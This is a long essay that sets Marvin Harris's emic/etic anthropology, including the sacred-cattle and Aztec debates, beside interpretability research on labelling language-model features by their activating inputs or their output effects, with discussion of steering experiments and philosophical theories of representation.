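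The calf ratio is easy to explain this way. An owner with no work for an ox gives the male calf less milk, and the make-up of the herd changes within a few years, even if no one knows the ratio for the district. For the taboo, one could suppose that families who ate their oxen in a famine lost their farms, while families who held back survived and taught the ban to their children. That would be selection in the full sense, because families differed, the difference affected who survived, and the survivors passed the practice on. But this is a conjecture about centuries of famines, and the calf figures are not evidence for or against it. The figures are evidence that owners match their herds to the work available while respecting a ban on slaughter, which they could do whatever the ban's origin.

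A practice may also persist for different reasons than the ones that started it. Batra (1981), in *Cows and Cow-slaughter in India*, describes cows as "the deciding factor in elections" and notes that India's highest court has ruled on them. Politicians who win votes by defending the cow have a reason to maintain the taboo even where tractors have replaced oxen. R. Brian Ferguson, an anthropologist whose approach is close to Harris's, made a similar general point, using a case in which political structure changed infrastructure. As Buzney and Marcoux recount, he argued that acts of the US Congress had kept inefficient sugar plantations going in Puerto Rico, and that the plantations' eventual collapse caused hardship across the island.

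### What the critics disputed

Economists and others were arguing over the cattle within a few years of Harris's first article on them, in 1966. *An approach to the sacred cow of India* (Heston, 1971) drew comments from nine scholars, including Harris. According to Greenwood (1984), in a chapter also called *Cultural Materialism*, Heston accepted that the cattle do useful ecological work but argued that India would be better off with fewer of them. Harris replied that cutting the herd would eliminate small farmers and benefit large ones. Both could be right, because a herd too large for the country's supply of fodder may still suit a smallholder who needs a pair of oxen in the same week as all the neighbours. The role of the cattle depends on whether one treats the national economy or the household as the system, and Harris's reply assumes the household.

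Greenwood credits Harris with making researchers take the cattle seriously, and thinks the cattle are probably the case for which Harris had the best evidence. But the argument depends on fine adjustments in local conditions, while Harris's picture of the environment covers roughly all of India. Ecologists may need hundreds of pages to describe one fairly simple ecosystem before they can add even a few human activities.

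A more general complaint is that Harris had no measure of how well adapted a society is. He held that the Yanomamo of Venezuela had already damaged the habitat they depended on, and explained this by suggesting that they had only recently taken up farming. Greenwood objects that without an independent estimate of how long adaptation takes, Harris could count any society in balance with its surroundings as confirming his theory and excuse any other as not having had enough time. Harris also allowed that some food taboos have social rather than ecological functions, and wrote that he did not claim to explain every belief and practice of every culture. Greenwood calls this caveat "the ultimate fudge factor". That is a little harsh, since a theory may reasonably cover only some cases, but Harris needed to say in advance which ones.

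He came closer to doing so for the Aztecs. In an exchange of letters with the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins in The New York Review of Books, Harris argued that early states usually gave up eating prisoners of war because captives were worth more as peasants or slaves. The Aztec state was the exception because it had no cattle, sheep or pigs, and its people had hunted out most of the wild game. Its rulers lacked the meat that rulers elsewhere used to reward loyal soldiers, so they gave their soldiers human flesh. Unlike the account of the cattle taboo, this one identifies who kept the practice going and what they gained.

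Sahlins disputed the benefit of eating the victims. Maize and beans eaten together, he wrote, already supplied the amino acids for which people need meat, and the greatest sacrifices fell at harvest time, when food was most plentiful. Using Harris's figure of 15,000 victims a year, he calculated that if only the elite of the capital, some 75,000 people, ate them, each would get about a mouthful of hamburger a day. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a mouthful of meat contains perhaps two grams of protein, and Harris had estimated that an average Aztec got no more than two or three grams a day from all other animals. The point about maize and beans is more serious. If the ordinary diet was adequate, the flesh met no nutritional need, and Harris would have to explain the practice by the flesh's value as a prize. Soldiers may well have valued it, but the scarcity of protein would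 then explain much less.

The debate over the cattle lasted more than three decades and involved economic, psychoanalytic and other approaches. Korom, who surveyed it, remarks that the debate seems to have little bearing on the average Hindu.

### A mother's twenty-five requests

The deaths of Harris's calves did not depend on what anyone said about them. Speech seems harder to study with an etic approach because people speak to convey meanings, and in 1968 Harris had written that meanings and purposes were inaccessible from an etic point of view. By 1976 he had changed his mind, and held that words have a meaning that an observer can identify without claiming anything about what the speaker has in mind.

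His example comes from studies in which researchers videotaped family life in New York households to find out who gave way to whom. They counted requests, a category they defined themselves to include calls for attention ("Mom!"), action and information. In English, they could identify a request by its grammar and tone, such as a missing pronoun or an emphatic or rising voice. People in these households did not comply with about three requests in five.

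In one scene, a mother told her eight-year-old son to leave the dog alone twelve times between 10:50 and 11:24 in the morning. Between 10:40 and 11:29 she also made thirteen requests about the radio, most of them to turn it down or keep his hands off it. Harris doubted that one could assume she meant to be taken seriously, since she could have switched off the radio herself or put the boy and the dog in separate rooms. Perhaps she only wanted to show disapproval, or was punishing herself by making requests she knew he would ignore. The boy may have thought she was not serious, or he may have thought she was and rejected her authority. Harris held that only questioning them could decide between these readings, and that mother and son might give different answers. Whatever they said, "Leave him alone" would still be a request to leave the dog alone. Harris located this etic, or surface, meaning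 in the message, and the emic meanings in the heads of the speaker and the hearer.

The distinction lets a researcher count requests and compare households without first settling what each mother intended. The count also shows how often people ignore one another, which interviews might miss. Harris foresaw the objection that surface meaning is emic after all, since the words mean what they do only because English speakers use them that way, and by his own slogan an eme always remains an eme. He replied that observers, as competent speakers of a language, can agree on the surface meaning of a sentence in it without questioning anyone, and that when they translate from another language, they look for the nearest equivalent in their own. Some of the coders who identified requests on the tapes were not native English speakers.

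This reply shows that the coders did not have to question this particular mother. They still relied on English speakers, from whom they had learned what "leave him alone" means. For phonemes, Harris had left the judgement of "same" or "different" to native speakers. With the videotapes, the observer makes that judgement silently, as a native speaker or as someone who has learned to judge like one. Surface meaning is therefore public in the sense that it does not depend on what one speaker has in mind at the time, but it still depends on a community of speakers.

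### Whether etic description is only the observer's own emics

If observers rely on their own language to identify a request, their categories may all come from their own culture. Harris attributed to the French structuralist Claude Lévi-Strauss the objection that etics is "nothing but the emics of the observers". He conceded that it held a little truth, because what an observer records exists partly in the observer's head. Otherwise he treated it as a revival of the philosophy of George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century bishop who held that things exist only in minds. He wrote that anyone who believes the behaviour stream exists only in observers' minds should, to be consistent, doubt that the observers exist.

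That refutes a view few anthropologists hold. Someone can accept that calves die whether or not anybody counts them and still doubt that "cost" and "benefit" are the right terms for explaining their deaths. Harris himself had defined etic distinctions as those that the community of scientific observers judges appropriate, and he denied that direct observation is possible, even of who lives in a household. So he had already conceded that etic categories belong to a particular group of people.

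Sahlins made the objection in this more modest form. He wrote that anthropologists can mistake their own "native folklore" for scientific categories. He thought Harris's interest in protein reflected a long-standing Anglo-American fascination with meat, and that his weighing of costs and benefits reflected the habits of capitalist business. Harris answered that his costs and benefits concerned human needs, not money. People everywhere need food, sex, rest, health and approval, he argued, and researchers could estimate the costs and benefits from death rates, diet, disease and hours of work. This is a good answer for food and health, but a weaker one for approval, because what earns a person approval differs between societies, and a researcher would have to ask the people who live there.

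Greenwood asks how Harris could be objective if material conditions shape people's ideas, since they presumably shaped Harris's correct ideas about cattle as well as Heston's mistaken ones. He finds no clear answer in Harris, only a suggestion that the short-lived abundance of capitalism has let some people lose touch with the real world. Greenwood points out that material causes would then be less uniform than the theory requires. This objection is a problem for Harris's account of where ideas come from, but less of one for his account of the calves, because an idea can pass a test whatever its origin, and Harris asked for procedures that independent observers could repeat.

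Some of Harris's etic categories meet that standard better than others. Two people from different cultures should count the same number of dead calves in a village, but they might not agree that the calves had starved, since "starved" implies a cause and perhaps some blame. A farmer in Kerala could accept Harris's count and still say that the males were weak. To settle the matter, someone would have to measure how long owners let each calf feed and see whether males that fed as long as females still died more often.

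## Naming a feature by what activates it and by what it does to the output

A feature has an input label, which describes the text on which it is active, and an output label, which describes what it makes the model more or less likely to output. Harris could describe one herd of cattle in two ways because he and the farmers used different categories, but the same researcher can write both labels for a feature. The blog post *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* gives the example of a feature that is active on dangerous requests, such as a request for help building a bomb, and makes the model more likely to refuse. "Dangerous request" and "refusal" would both be accurate names for it.

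### Reading along one direction and writing along another

A neuron in an MLP has two vectors. Its reading vector $r$ determines how strongly it responds to the residual stream $x$, and its writing vector $w$ is the direction it adds to the stream when it is active. With a threshold $\theta$, the activation and the contribution are

$$a = \text{ReLU}(r \cdot x - \theta), \qquad \text{contribution} = a\,w.$$

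These formulas don't require $r$ and $w$ to be alike. Suppose the stream is (3, 1), the reading vector is (1, 0) and the threshold is 1. The activation is then 3 − 1 = 2, and the second number in the stream doesn't affect it. If the writing vector is (0, 1), the neuron adds (0, 2) to the stream. Suppose the rows of the unembedding matrix are (1, 0) for "market", (0, 1) for "war" and (0, −1) for "peace". The neuron then adds 0 to the score of "market", 2 to the score of "war" and −2 to the score of "peace". If the three words would otherwise have equal scores, and so a probability of one third each, their probabilities become about 0.12, 0.87 and 0.02.

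Suppose also that the first number in the stream is large when the text is about rival companies. Someone who saw only the activating text would call the neuron "business rivalry", and someone who saw only the change in scores would call it "war".

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave early evidence that real MLPs work this way. They call the reading vectors keys and the writing vectors values. For 160 keys from a 16-layer model, graduate students looked at the 25 pieces of text that activated each key most, and found at least one recurring pattern for every key. One key, for example, responded to text that broke off inside a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7". The researchers then checked whether the word each value promoted most was the next word in its key's strongest example. The two almost never matched in the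 lower ten layers, and matched in up to 3.5 per cent of cases in the upper ones. That rate is low but far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance, since the test requires an exact match from a vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens. This suggests that some neurons in the upper layers write a likely continuation of what they read. One value in layer 15 promoted "part" most, and "part" was the next word in 92 per cent of its key's top 50 examples, including "owing in large part".

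Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, measured the cosine of the angle between the reading and writing vectors of neurons in 12 language models. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. A neuron with a cosine near 1 adds more of what it responds to, which they call enrichment, while one with a cosine near −1 removes what it responds to, which they call depletion. In all 12 models, the median cosine is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. (Neurons in these models have a second reading vector that acts as a gate, so the full classification has six classes.) A depletion neuron might respond when "review" is already a likely next word in the stream, and then lower its score. A label based on the activating text would correctly mention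 "review" but wrongly suggest that the neuron promotes it. There are also intermediate cases, such as a neuron that responds to "Ireland" and writes "Dublin".

An SAE feature also has two vectors, a row of the encoder matrix that reads and a column of the decoder matrix that writes. Because an SAE reconstructs its own input, a feature in the residual stream writes back roughly what it read. Its two labels can still differ because later layers may respond to that direction in ways that the activating text does not reveal. The model also predicts the next word, while the feature is active on the current one.

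### Three methods for writing labels

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual method of writing input labels with two methods of writing output labels. All three use GPT-4o mini as the "explainer" language model that writes the label, but they differ in the evidence it receives.

The usual method, MaxAct, runs the model over a large collection of text and records the activation $a_f(s,t)$ of feature $f$ at every token $t$ of every text $s$. The texts with the highest peaks,

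$$m_f(s) = \max_t a_f(s,t),$$

go to the explainer, sometimes with a few weaker examples, and the explainer describes what they share. The result is a summary of text by an outside model, and whether it also captures what the feature means to the model under study is a separate question.

VocabProj needs no text at all. It multiplies the feature's writing vector $v_f$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, after the normalisation that the network applies at its last layer:

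$$z = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f).$$

This gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. In the toy case, without the normalisation, the numbers are 0 for "market", 1 for "war" and −1 for "peace". The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest numbers and the 50 with the lowest, and names a theme. The method treats the feature as if it wrote directly to the output, so it leaves out everything the later layers do with the feature.

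TokenChange includes the later layers, because it intervenes on the running model. The researchers pass 32 random snippets of text through the model, once normally and once with the feature clamped at a high value $m$. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, they average the change in its logit $\ell_v$ over all snippets and positions:

$$\Delta_v = \text{mean}_{s,t}\left[\ell_v(s,t \mid a_f = m) - \ell_v(s,t)\right].$$

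The explainer then receives the 20 tokens at each end of the list. In the toy case, clamping the activation at 10 instead of 2 would add 8 to "war" and subtract 8 from "peace". TokenChange and VocabProj agree there because nothing comes between the feature and the output.

To choose between the encoder's reading vector and the decoder's writing vector for VocabProj, the researchers compared how well labels from each predicted what would activate the feature, which one might expect to favour the reading vector. The writing vector did better in all three models they tried, although with only 24 to 64 features per model, the margins of error overlap. The output methods also take much less computation than MaxAct. For the MLP features of Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, the researchers estimate that MaxAct takes about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and 390 times as much as TokenChange,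 even with a modest collection of 25,000 short texts.

### Testing the labels

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels for about 12,000 features and neurons from four models. They sampled 4,160 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, along with 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions.

In the input test, a language model receives the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the feature's average peak activation is higher on the first five.

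For the output test, the researchers clamp the feature while the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think". They repeat this at four strengths, two positive and two negative, chosen so that each feature shifts the model's next-token probabilities by a similar amount, which gives 12 short texts. They produce two more sets of 12 in the same way from two other features picked at random. A judge, again a language model, receives the label and the three sets and picks the set that fits the label, so guessing would succeed one time in three.

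The table gives the percentage of labels that passed each test, with the input test before the slash and the output test after it. The margins of error are between one and three percentage points.

| Method | Gemma-2, residual stream | Gemma-2, MLP | Llama-3.1, residual stream | Llama-3.1 Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
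| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| One label from all the evidence | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| Three labels joined together | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

MaxAct does better than the output methods on the input test in every column. It usually does worse on the output test, where it scores 35.1 per cent for the MLP features of Gemma-2. That is barely above chance, so knowing what activated those features hardly helped the judge recognise their effects.

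Output methods have a clear advantage on the output test for Gemma-2 and for the Llama neurons, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that these methods do best across all models and feature types. In the residual stream of Llama-3.1, MaxAct scores more than seven points higher than VocabProj and is level with TokenChange. In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, all three methods score between 42 and 45 per cent.

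The input scores are hard to compare between columns because the test counts a tie as a failure. An SAE feature is inactive on most text, so a poor label will often produce ten sentences with no activation, which is a tie, and the label fails. A neuron is seldom at exactly zero, so ties are rare and even a useless label should pass about half the time. This probably explains much of the gap between MaxAct's scores in the two Llama columns, 30.3 and 85.6 per cent.

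Combining the evidence generally helps. The benefit is clearest for the residual stream of Gemma-2, where a single label based on all the evidence scores eight to ten points higher on each test than the best single method. But three labels joined end to end also do well on the output test, which gives the judge several chances to find a match. The fuller label may therefore come closer to the feature's one true meaning, but the result fits equally well with a feature that has two different descriptions, each useful for its own test.

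Both tests depend on language models as writers and judges. Three graduate students repeated the judging task on 100 features, and a statistical comparison supported using the model in their place. Six graduate students also rated labels for 100 Gemma-2 features directly and again found MaxAct better on inputs and VocabProj better on outputs, although VocabProj did slightly worse on outputs than in the automated test. The researchers describe the output test as fairly noisy and add that output methods may fail for features that no word expresses naturally, such as one that tracks position in a text.

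### Business rivalry and war

The toy neuron is a simplified version of a feature that Gur-Arieh and colleagues use as their main illustration. The text that most activates that feature includes "a full out bidding war", "the culture wars", "triumphs on the financial side" and a remark about how Amazon could win. The explainer used such text to produce a label about bidding and offers in a competitive context. The feature promotes forms of the word "war" in several languages, including the Spanish *guerra*, so its output label is "war". Together, the labels describe a feature that promotes "war" in talk of business and society, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

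Two of those four texts contain the word "war". The explainer could have mentioned it but gave a theme that also covered the other examples. Some of the difference between the two labels therefore comes from what the explainer summarised rather than from the feature.

To see how often the labels differ, the researchers compared the MaxAct and VocabProj labels of 100 Gemma-2 features by hand.

| Relation | Share | Example of an input label | Output label of the same feature |
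|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, especially horror, drama and fantasy | Genres of storytelling, especially horror and suspense |
| Composition | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks, weekends and months |
| Abstraction | 23% | Bird species and wildlife | Birdwatching and ornithology |
| Different | 13% | Notable places, organisations and events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalisation |

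In a composition, the labels describe different things that fit together. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* lists "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral" among the words that most activate the feature in the second row, and "day", "week" and "year" among the tokens it promotes. The feature helps to complete phrases such as "election year" and "inauguration day". In an abstraction, the output label is supposed to be broader than the input label, but the example is not very convincing, because birdwatching is not really a broader idea than birds.

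The last row may overstate the difference. For the same feature, TokenChange produced a label about variations of the word "general", and the theme of self-reflection and purpose looks like the explainer's overinterpretation of a list of tokens like "general" and "generalisation". But the share of features with unrelated labels may well be higher than 13 per cent in the SAEs as a whole, because the researchers considered only labels that had passed both tests. This would usually have excluded features whose input labels didn't help predict their effects.

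### Features with no known input

An input label also depends on which texts the researcher searched. Up to 29 per cent of the features in some Gemma-2 SAEs counted as dead because no text in the collection had activated them. Appell had a similar worry about rare social behaviour. Gur-Arieh and colleagues could still write output labels for dead features, since neither VocabProj nor TokenChange requires text that activates them. They then worked backwards from these labels to possible inputs.

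For each of 1,850 dead features from Gemma-2 2B, they tried 150 sentences that a language model wrote to match the output labels, and about 1,450 strings of tokens from the VocabProj and TokenChange lists. Of the features from the residual stream, 62 per cent activated on at least one prompt, compared with 9.1 per cent of those from the MLP layers. One revived feature, with an output label about gaming, players and game mechanics, activated on the prompt "Player Agency: Choices and consequences, branching narratives."

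In 73 per cent of the successes, a start-of-text marker followed by a single token from the feature's own output list was enough to activate the feature. This would be expected in the residual stream if a feature writes back roughly what it reads. The much lower rate in the MLP layers suggests that what a feature reads and what it writes are less alike there. Since the researchers made about 1,600 attempts per feature, luck may account for some of the successes. But the experiment shows that a feature can lack an input label merely because nobody had given the model the right text.

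### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, wanted to find which features were worth steering rather than write better labels. They gave each feature two scores. Both start from $L$, the set of 20 tokens that rank highest when one projects the feature's writing vector onto the vocabulary, as VocabProj does.

For the input score, they collected between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activated the feature and took the most active token from each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the fraction of them that also appear in $L$:

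$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|T|}.$$

For the output score, they gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and steered the feature strongly. They then found the member of $L$ that ranked highest among the model's predictions for the next token. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they calculate

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

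For a token near the top of the ranking, the factor in brackets is almost 1, so the output score is roughly the rise in the probability of the feature's best token.

The input score measures whether the tokens that activate a feature are the same as the tokens it writes. Its name is a little misleading, because the score does not measure how clearly the feature responds to one kind of text. The toy neuron responds perfectly clearly to business rivalry, but its input score is zero if "bid" and "takeover" activate it while its writing vector points to "war".

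Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tend to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, output scores rise and input scores fall to nearly zero. Features in the layers between tend to score low on both. Because few features score high on both, the researchers distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly promote tokens.

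The projection onto the vocabulary is known to be less reliable in early layers. Arad and colleagues respond that many early features still have coherent token lists, with high input scores as early as the first two layers. This addresses the concern about the lists, but a feature with a low output score could still have a large effect, because the score doesn't include changes in the probability of tokens outside $L$.

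### "Primary" and "school"

One of Arad and colleagues' examples shows such an effect. A feature in layer 8 has a list that begins with five spellings of "primary", and tokens like "primary" also activate it, so its input score is 0.822. Its output score is only 0.000005. When they steered it weakly after the words "She saw a", the model wrote about a woman in black clothes. At medium strength the woman became a teacher, which they count as no effect, though it may have been a slight effect. When they steered it strongly, the model kept repeating "school", with an occasional "primary school".

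The model behaved as if the current word were "primary". The feature seems to indicate that this is the current word, and the later layers predict the word that usually follows it. The effect therefore follows from the feature's meaning but doesn't resemble it. The output label "school" would be accurate for this experiment, but it would wrongly suggest that the feature is about education. In a passage about American politics, the same steering might well produce "election".

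The input label predicts the feature's effect on the output only for someone who also knows which words tend to follow "primary". In the network, the later layers supply that information. Kay's residence rule similarly needed additional facts about land and kin.

By contrast, Arad and colleagues steered a feature in layer 22 whose output label, a list of forms of "hair", directly describes its effect. Its input score is 0 and its output score is 0.808, meaning that steering gave a single "hair" token a probability of about 80 per cent after "In my experience,". At a suitable strength, the model continued "She saw a" by describing a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, it wrote only "hair".

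A few features score high on both measures, but many of them behave more like "primary" than like "hair". One feature's list begins with forms of "contact" and includes "lenses" further down, and steering the feature makes the model write "lenses" repeatedly. Other features have "long" at or near the top of their lists and produce "term", or have "enter" there and produce "into". Their output scores are high because the usual next word happened to be among the 20 tokens in $L$. If "school" had been on the list for "primary", that feature would presumably have had a higher output score too, even though it worked the same way. To check this reading, Arad and colleagues measured how often the generated word and the top word on the list occur together in ordinary text. Features with high input scores tended to produce words that commonly occur alongside their top token, whatever their output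 score.

### Choosing features to steer

Selecting features by output score makes steering more successful. Arad and colleagues generated 50 texts per feature and counted how many tokens from $L$ appeared in each. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 for all features, and between 1.1 and 1.4 for those with an output score above 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Among features from late layers alone, the average still rose from about 0.8 to the same level, so choosing late layers doesn't fully explain the result. The result is partly circular, though, because the output score and the measure of success both use the same tokens.

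AxBench provides a more independent check. A language model rates steered replies from 0 to 2 on whether they include a given concept, read fluently and follow the instruction. In layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, steering scored 0.293 with all the features and 0.546 with only those that had an output score of at least 0.1. In layer 31, the same filter raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470. Arad and colleagues' filtered scores are therefore about 1.9 times their unfiltered ones in layer 20 and 1.2 times in layer 31. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold because they compare with the lower SAE scores that the benchmark's creators had published. Telling the model to mention the concept scored much higher than steering, at about 1.07.

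They conclude that the inputs that activate a feature have little value for predicting how well it will steer. *Steering LLMs?* found that features chosen by their inputs can steer well when the input labels are better. The researchers used the tags that people attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, instead of asking a language model to summarise the top texts. They looked for features that were active on most posts with a certain tag, such as "baseball", and on few others, and kept the 50 best matches. On AxBench, steering with these features came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, and matched it on several of the sites. The procedure also filtered features by output score, but removing this filter made only a modest difference, which surprised the researchers.

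The kind of concept may explain part of the disagreement. A text about baseball usually continues to be about baseball, so a feature that detects the topic can also promote it. The word "primary" is rarely followed by another "primary", so an input label should predict the effect better for a topic than for a single word. The researchers also kept only the best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each, so their result applies to features with unusually good input labels. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that how a feature's activation varies with a model's behaviour does not in general determine what changing the feature will do.

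Output labels have a weakness too, because they can depend on the strength of the steering. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* examines a feature in the small language model Qwen3-1.7B whose activating text suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model included such a disclaimer in 87.5 per cent of its replies to questions about its identity. Turning the feature far up eliminated the disclaimers. At half that strength, the model replaced them with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those replies were fully coherent. Turning down a similar feature in Gemma-2 2B by a moderate amount gave a cleaner result, in which the model dropped the disclaimer and spoke as a collective "we". A researcher who steered either feature at only one strength could write an output label that was wrong at another.

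## What "meaning to the model" could refer to

A researcher who reads the text that activates a feature and labels the feature "bird species" seems to be doing what Goodenough did on Truk, finding out which things someone else groups together. One could argue that input labels are therefore emic, with the model as the participant. On this argument, a feature marks a distinction that the model draws, and the inputs that activate the feature show what the distinction is, so a label that summarises those inputs states what the feature means to the model.

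A model may not qualify as a participant in Goodenough's sense. His participants belonged to a society and could reject a description of it. A network belongs to no society, but it learned from text written by members of many societies, so a distinction inside it may simply be one that English speakers draw. Anthropological work on language models concerns their use of language and their biases. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan, 2024) analyses the politeness of a conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, and deliberately avoids referring to the inner states of either. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) uses anthropological concepts to expose cultural assumptions in AI systems. Neither addresses what an internal feature means to the model.

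The claim that a feature marks a distinction the model draws is also doubtful, because an SAE feature may mark a difference that nothing later in the network responds to. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields use the word "representation", gives the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. Its brain may carry detailed information about the texture of the walls, which makes no difference to finding the food.

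Even when a feature matters to the network, the inputs that activate it fit many descriptions. Baker and colleagues mention cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a small piece of texture.

Harris would have called an input label etic, because its categories come from a person or a second language model, and neither has questioned the model being studied. The label would still be etic even though it describes something internal, just as the rule Harris inferred about starving male calves described the farmers' thought in the observer's terms.

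A list of texts that activate a feature doesn't establish which differences count for the network. Goodenough tried to establish which differences counted for the people he was describing. He too was an outsider, and he wrote his emic descriptions himself, in English, so the problem with a feature's label isn't that an outsider writes it.

### Vehicle and content

The argument looks better than it is because the word "feature" is used in two senses. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a forum post by a philosopher, collects passages in which interpretability researchers use it in both. In an influential paper on image classifiers, features are sometimes parts of the network, such as curve detectors in its early layers, and sometimes things in the picture that the network detects, such as a dog's head. Philosophers call the internal state that represents something the vehicle, and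 what it represents the content. On a map, for example, a blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content.

An SAE direction is a vehicle, and "bird species" describes a content. If one word covers both, a researcher who has found the direction and listed the text that activates it can seem to have found what it represents, even though what connects the direction to that content is still unexplained. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, ask what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. It might be the state's relation to inputs, outputs, training examples or other internal states.

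A feature's "meaning to the model" could refer to three main things: what the feature correlates with, how later parts of the network use it, or what the model reports when asked about it. The report is closest to what Harris wanted from an informant. But models are trained on a great deal of text about language models, so a model could give a plausible answer without any information about its own features. Its reports therefore need separate evidence to support them.

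### What a feature correlates with

An input label relies on correlation. For Baker and colleagues, this is the least demanding sense of "representation", in which an internal state represents anything it reliably varies with. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Baker and colleagues consider this sense useful for some research, such as comparing the mathematical properties of different networks' activations, but it doesn't allow for a state to misrepresent something.

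The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the difficulty with the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. If a mental state means whatever causes it, this one means "cat or crumpled paper", so the person was right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It also arises for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because on a pure correlation account, the feature's meaning includes all the unrelated text on which it is active. A researcher can exclude that text by counting only strong activations, but has then chosen where the category ends.

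A correlation may also involve information that the network never uses. Researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that a probe could succeed by using information that Othello-GPT itself ignores. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues that probing gives only an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use.

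The probe itself can also mislead. Davies and Khakzar (2024) note in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can memorise the right answers regardless of the network it is applied to. The problem is worse in larger models, because the number of possible accidental correlations between activations and outside properties grows with model size, according to a mathematical proof cited by Landau and Keren (2026) in *The Concept of Representation in ML*.

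### What later parts of the network treat it as

Animal signals suggest a way to allow for error. According to *Teleosemantics*, a book chapter on the theory of that name, vervet monkeys run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. The monkey that calls is the signal's producer, and the monkeys that respond are its consumers. The theory derives a call's content from the consumers' behaviour, so the call represents the circumstance in which their response would help a monkey survive. If a monkey gives the leopard alarm when there is no leopard, the call is false and the others climb trees unnecessarily.

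A call's content differs from the response it produces. The leopard alarm causes climbing, but it is about leopards. Similarly, a feature's content for later layers can differ from its output label. Arad and colleagues' "primary" feature produces "school" as a response. The condition that makes "school" a good prediction is that the current word is "primary", which is roughly the feature's input label. For the late feature that makes the model write "hair", little processing remains before the output, and raising the score of "hair" is a good prediction when "hair" comes next. Its content for the layers that use it is therefore close to its output label.

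Philosophers who accept this general approach still disagree about what a signal in a frog's visual system means. The signal comes from a detector that responds to anything suitably small, dark and moving, and it triggers the frog to dart out its tongue. Ruth Millikan holds that the signal means "frog food". Ancestral frogs snapped at many things, but only food nourished them, so only food explains why the prey-catching system that uses the signal survived. Karen Neander instead asks what the visual system that produces the signal was selected to respond to, which gives a content closer to "small, dark, moving thing".

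The minimal-pair test would favour the second description as the emic one. If someone replaces a fly with a moving pellet of the same size and colour, the frog still snaps. The difference between food and pellet affects the frog's health but not the mechanism that directs its tongue. "Frog food" is more like Harris's explanation of the cattle taboo, because it identifies the benefit that keeps a practice going, whether or not the participants can detect it.

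Paul Pietroski's thought experiment, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates the two more sharply. Colour-blind creatures called kimu acquire a mutation that gives them an internal state triggered by red. They enjoy the sight, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, a result she accepts. Pietroski objects that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. The kimu's behaviour depends on red, not on whether snorf are present. An emic account would therefore have to mention red, while the snorf would help explain why kimu respond to red at all.

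For "what later parts of the network treat it as" to be an emic notion, it must mean only the differences those parts respond to, not whatever made their responses useful during training.

Teleosemantic theories do need that history, and they usually find it in evolution. Landau and Keren note that the philosopher Nicholas Shea also allows functions to arise through learning and feedback, which would include trained networks. A direction would have a function in this sense if training preserved it because later layers used it to make better predictions. SAE directions complicate this because they come from a separate training run with a different objective.

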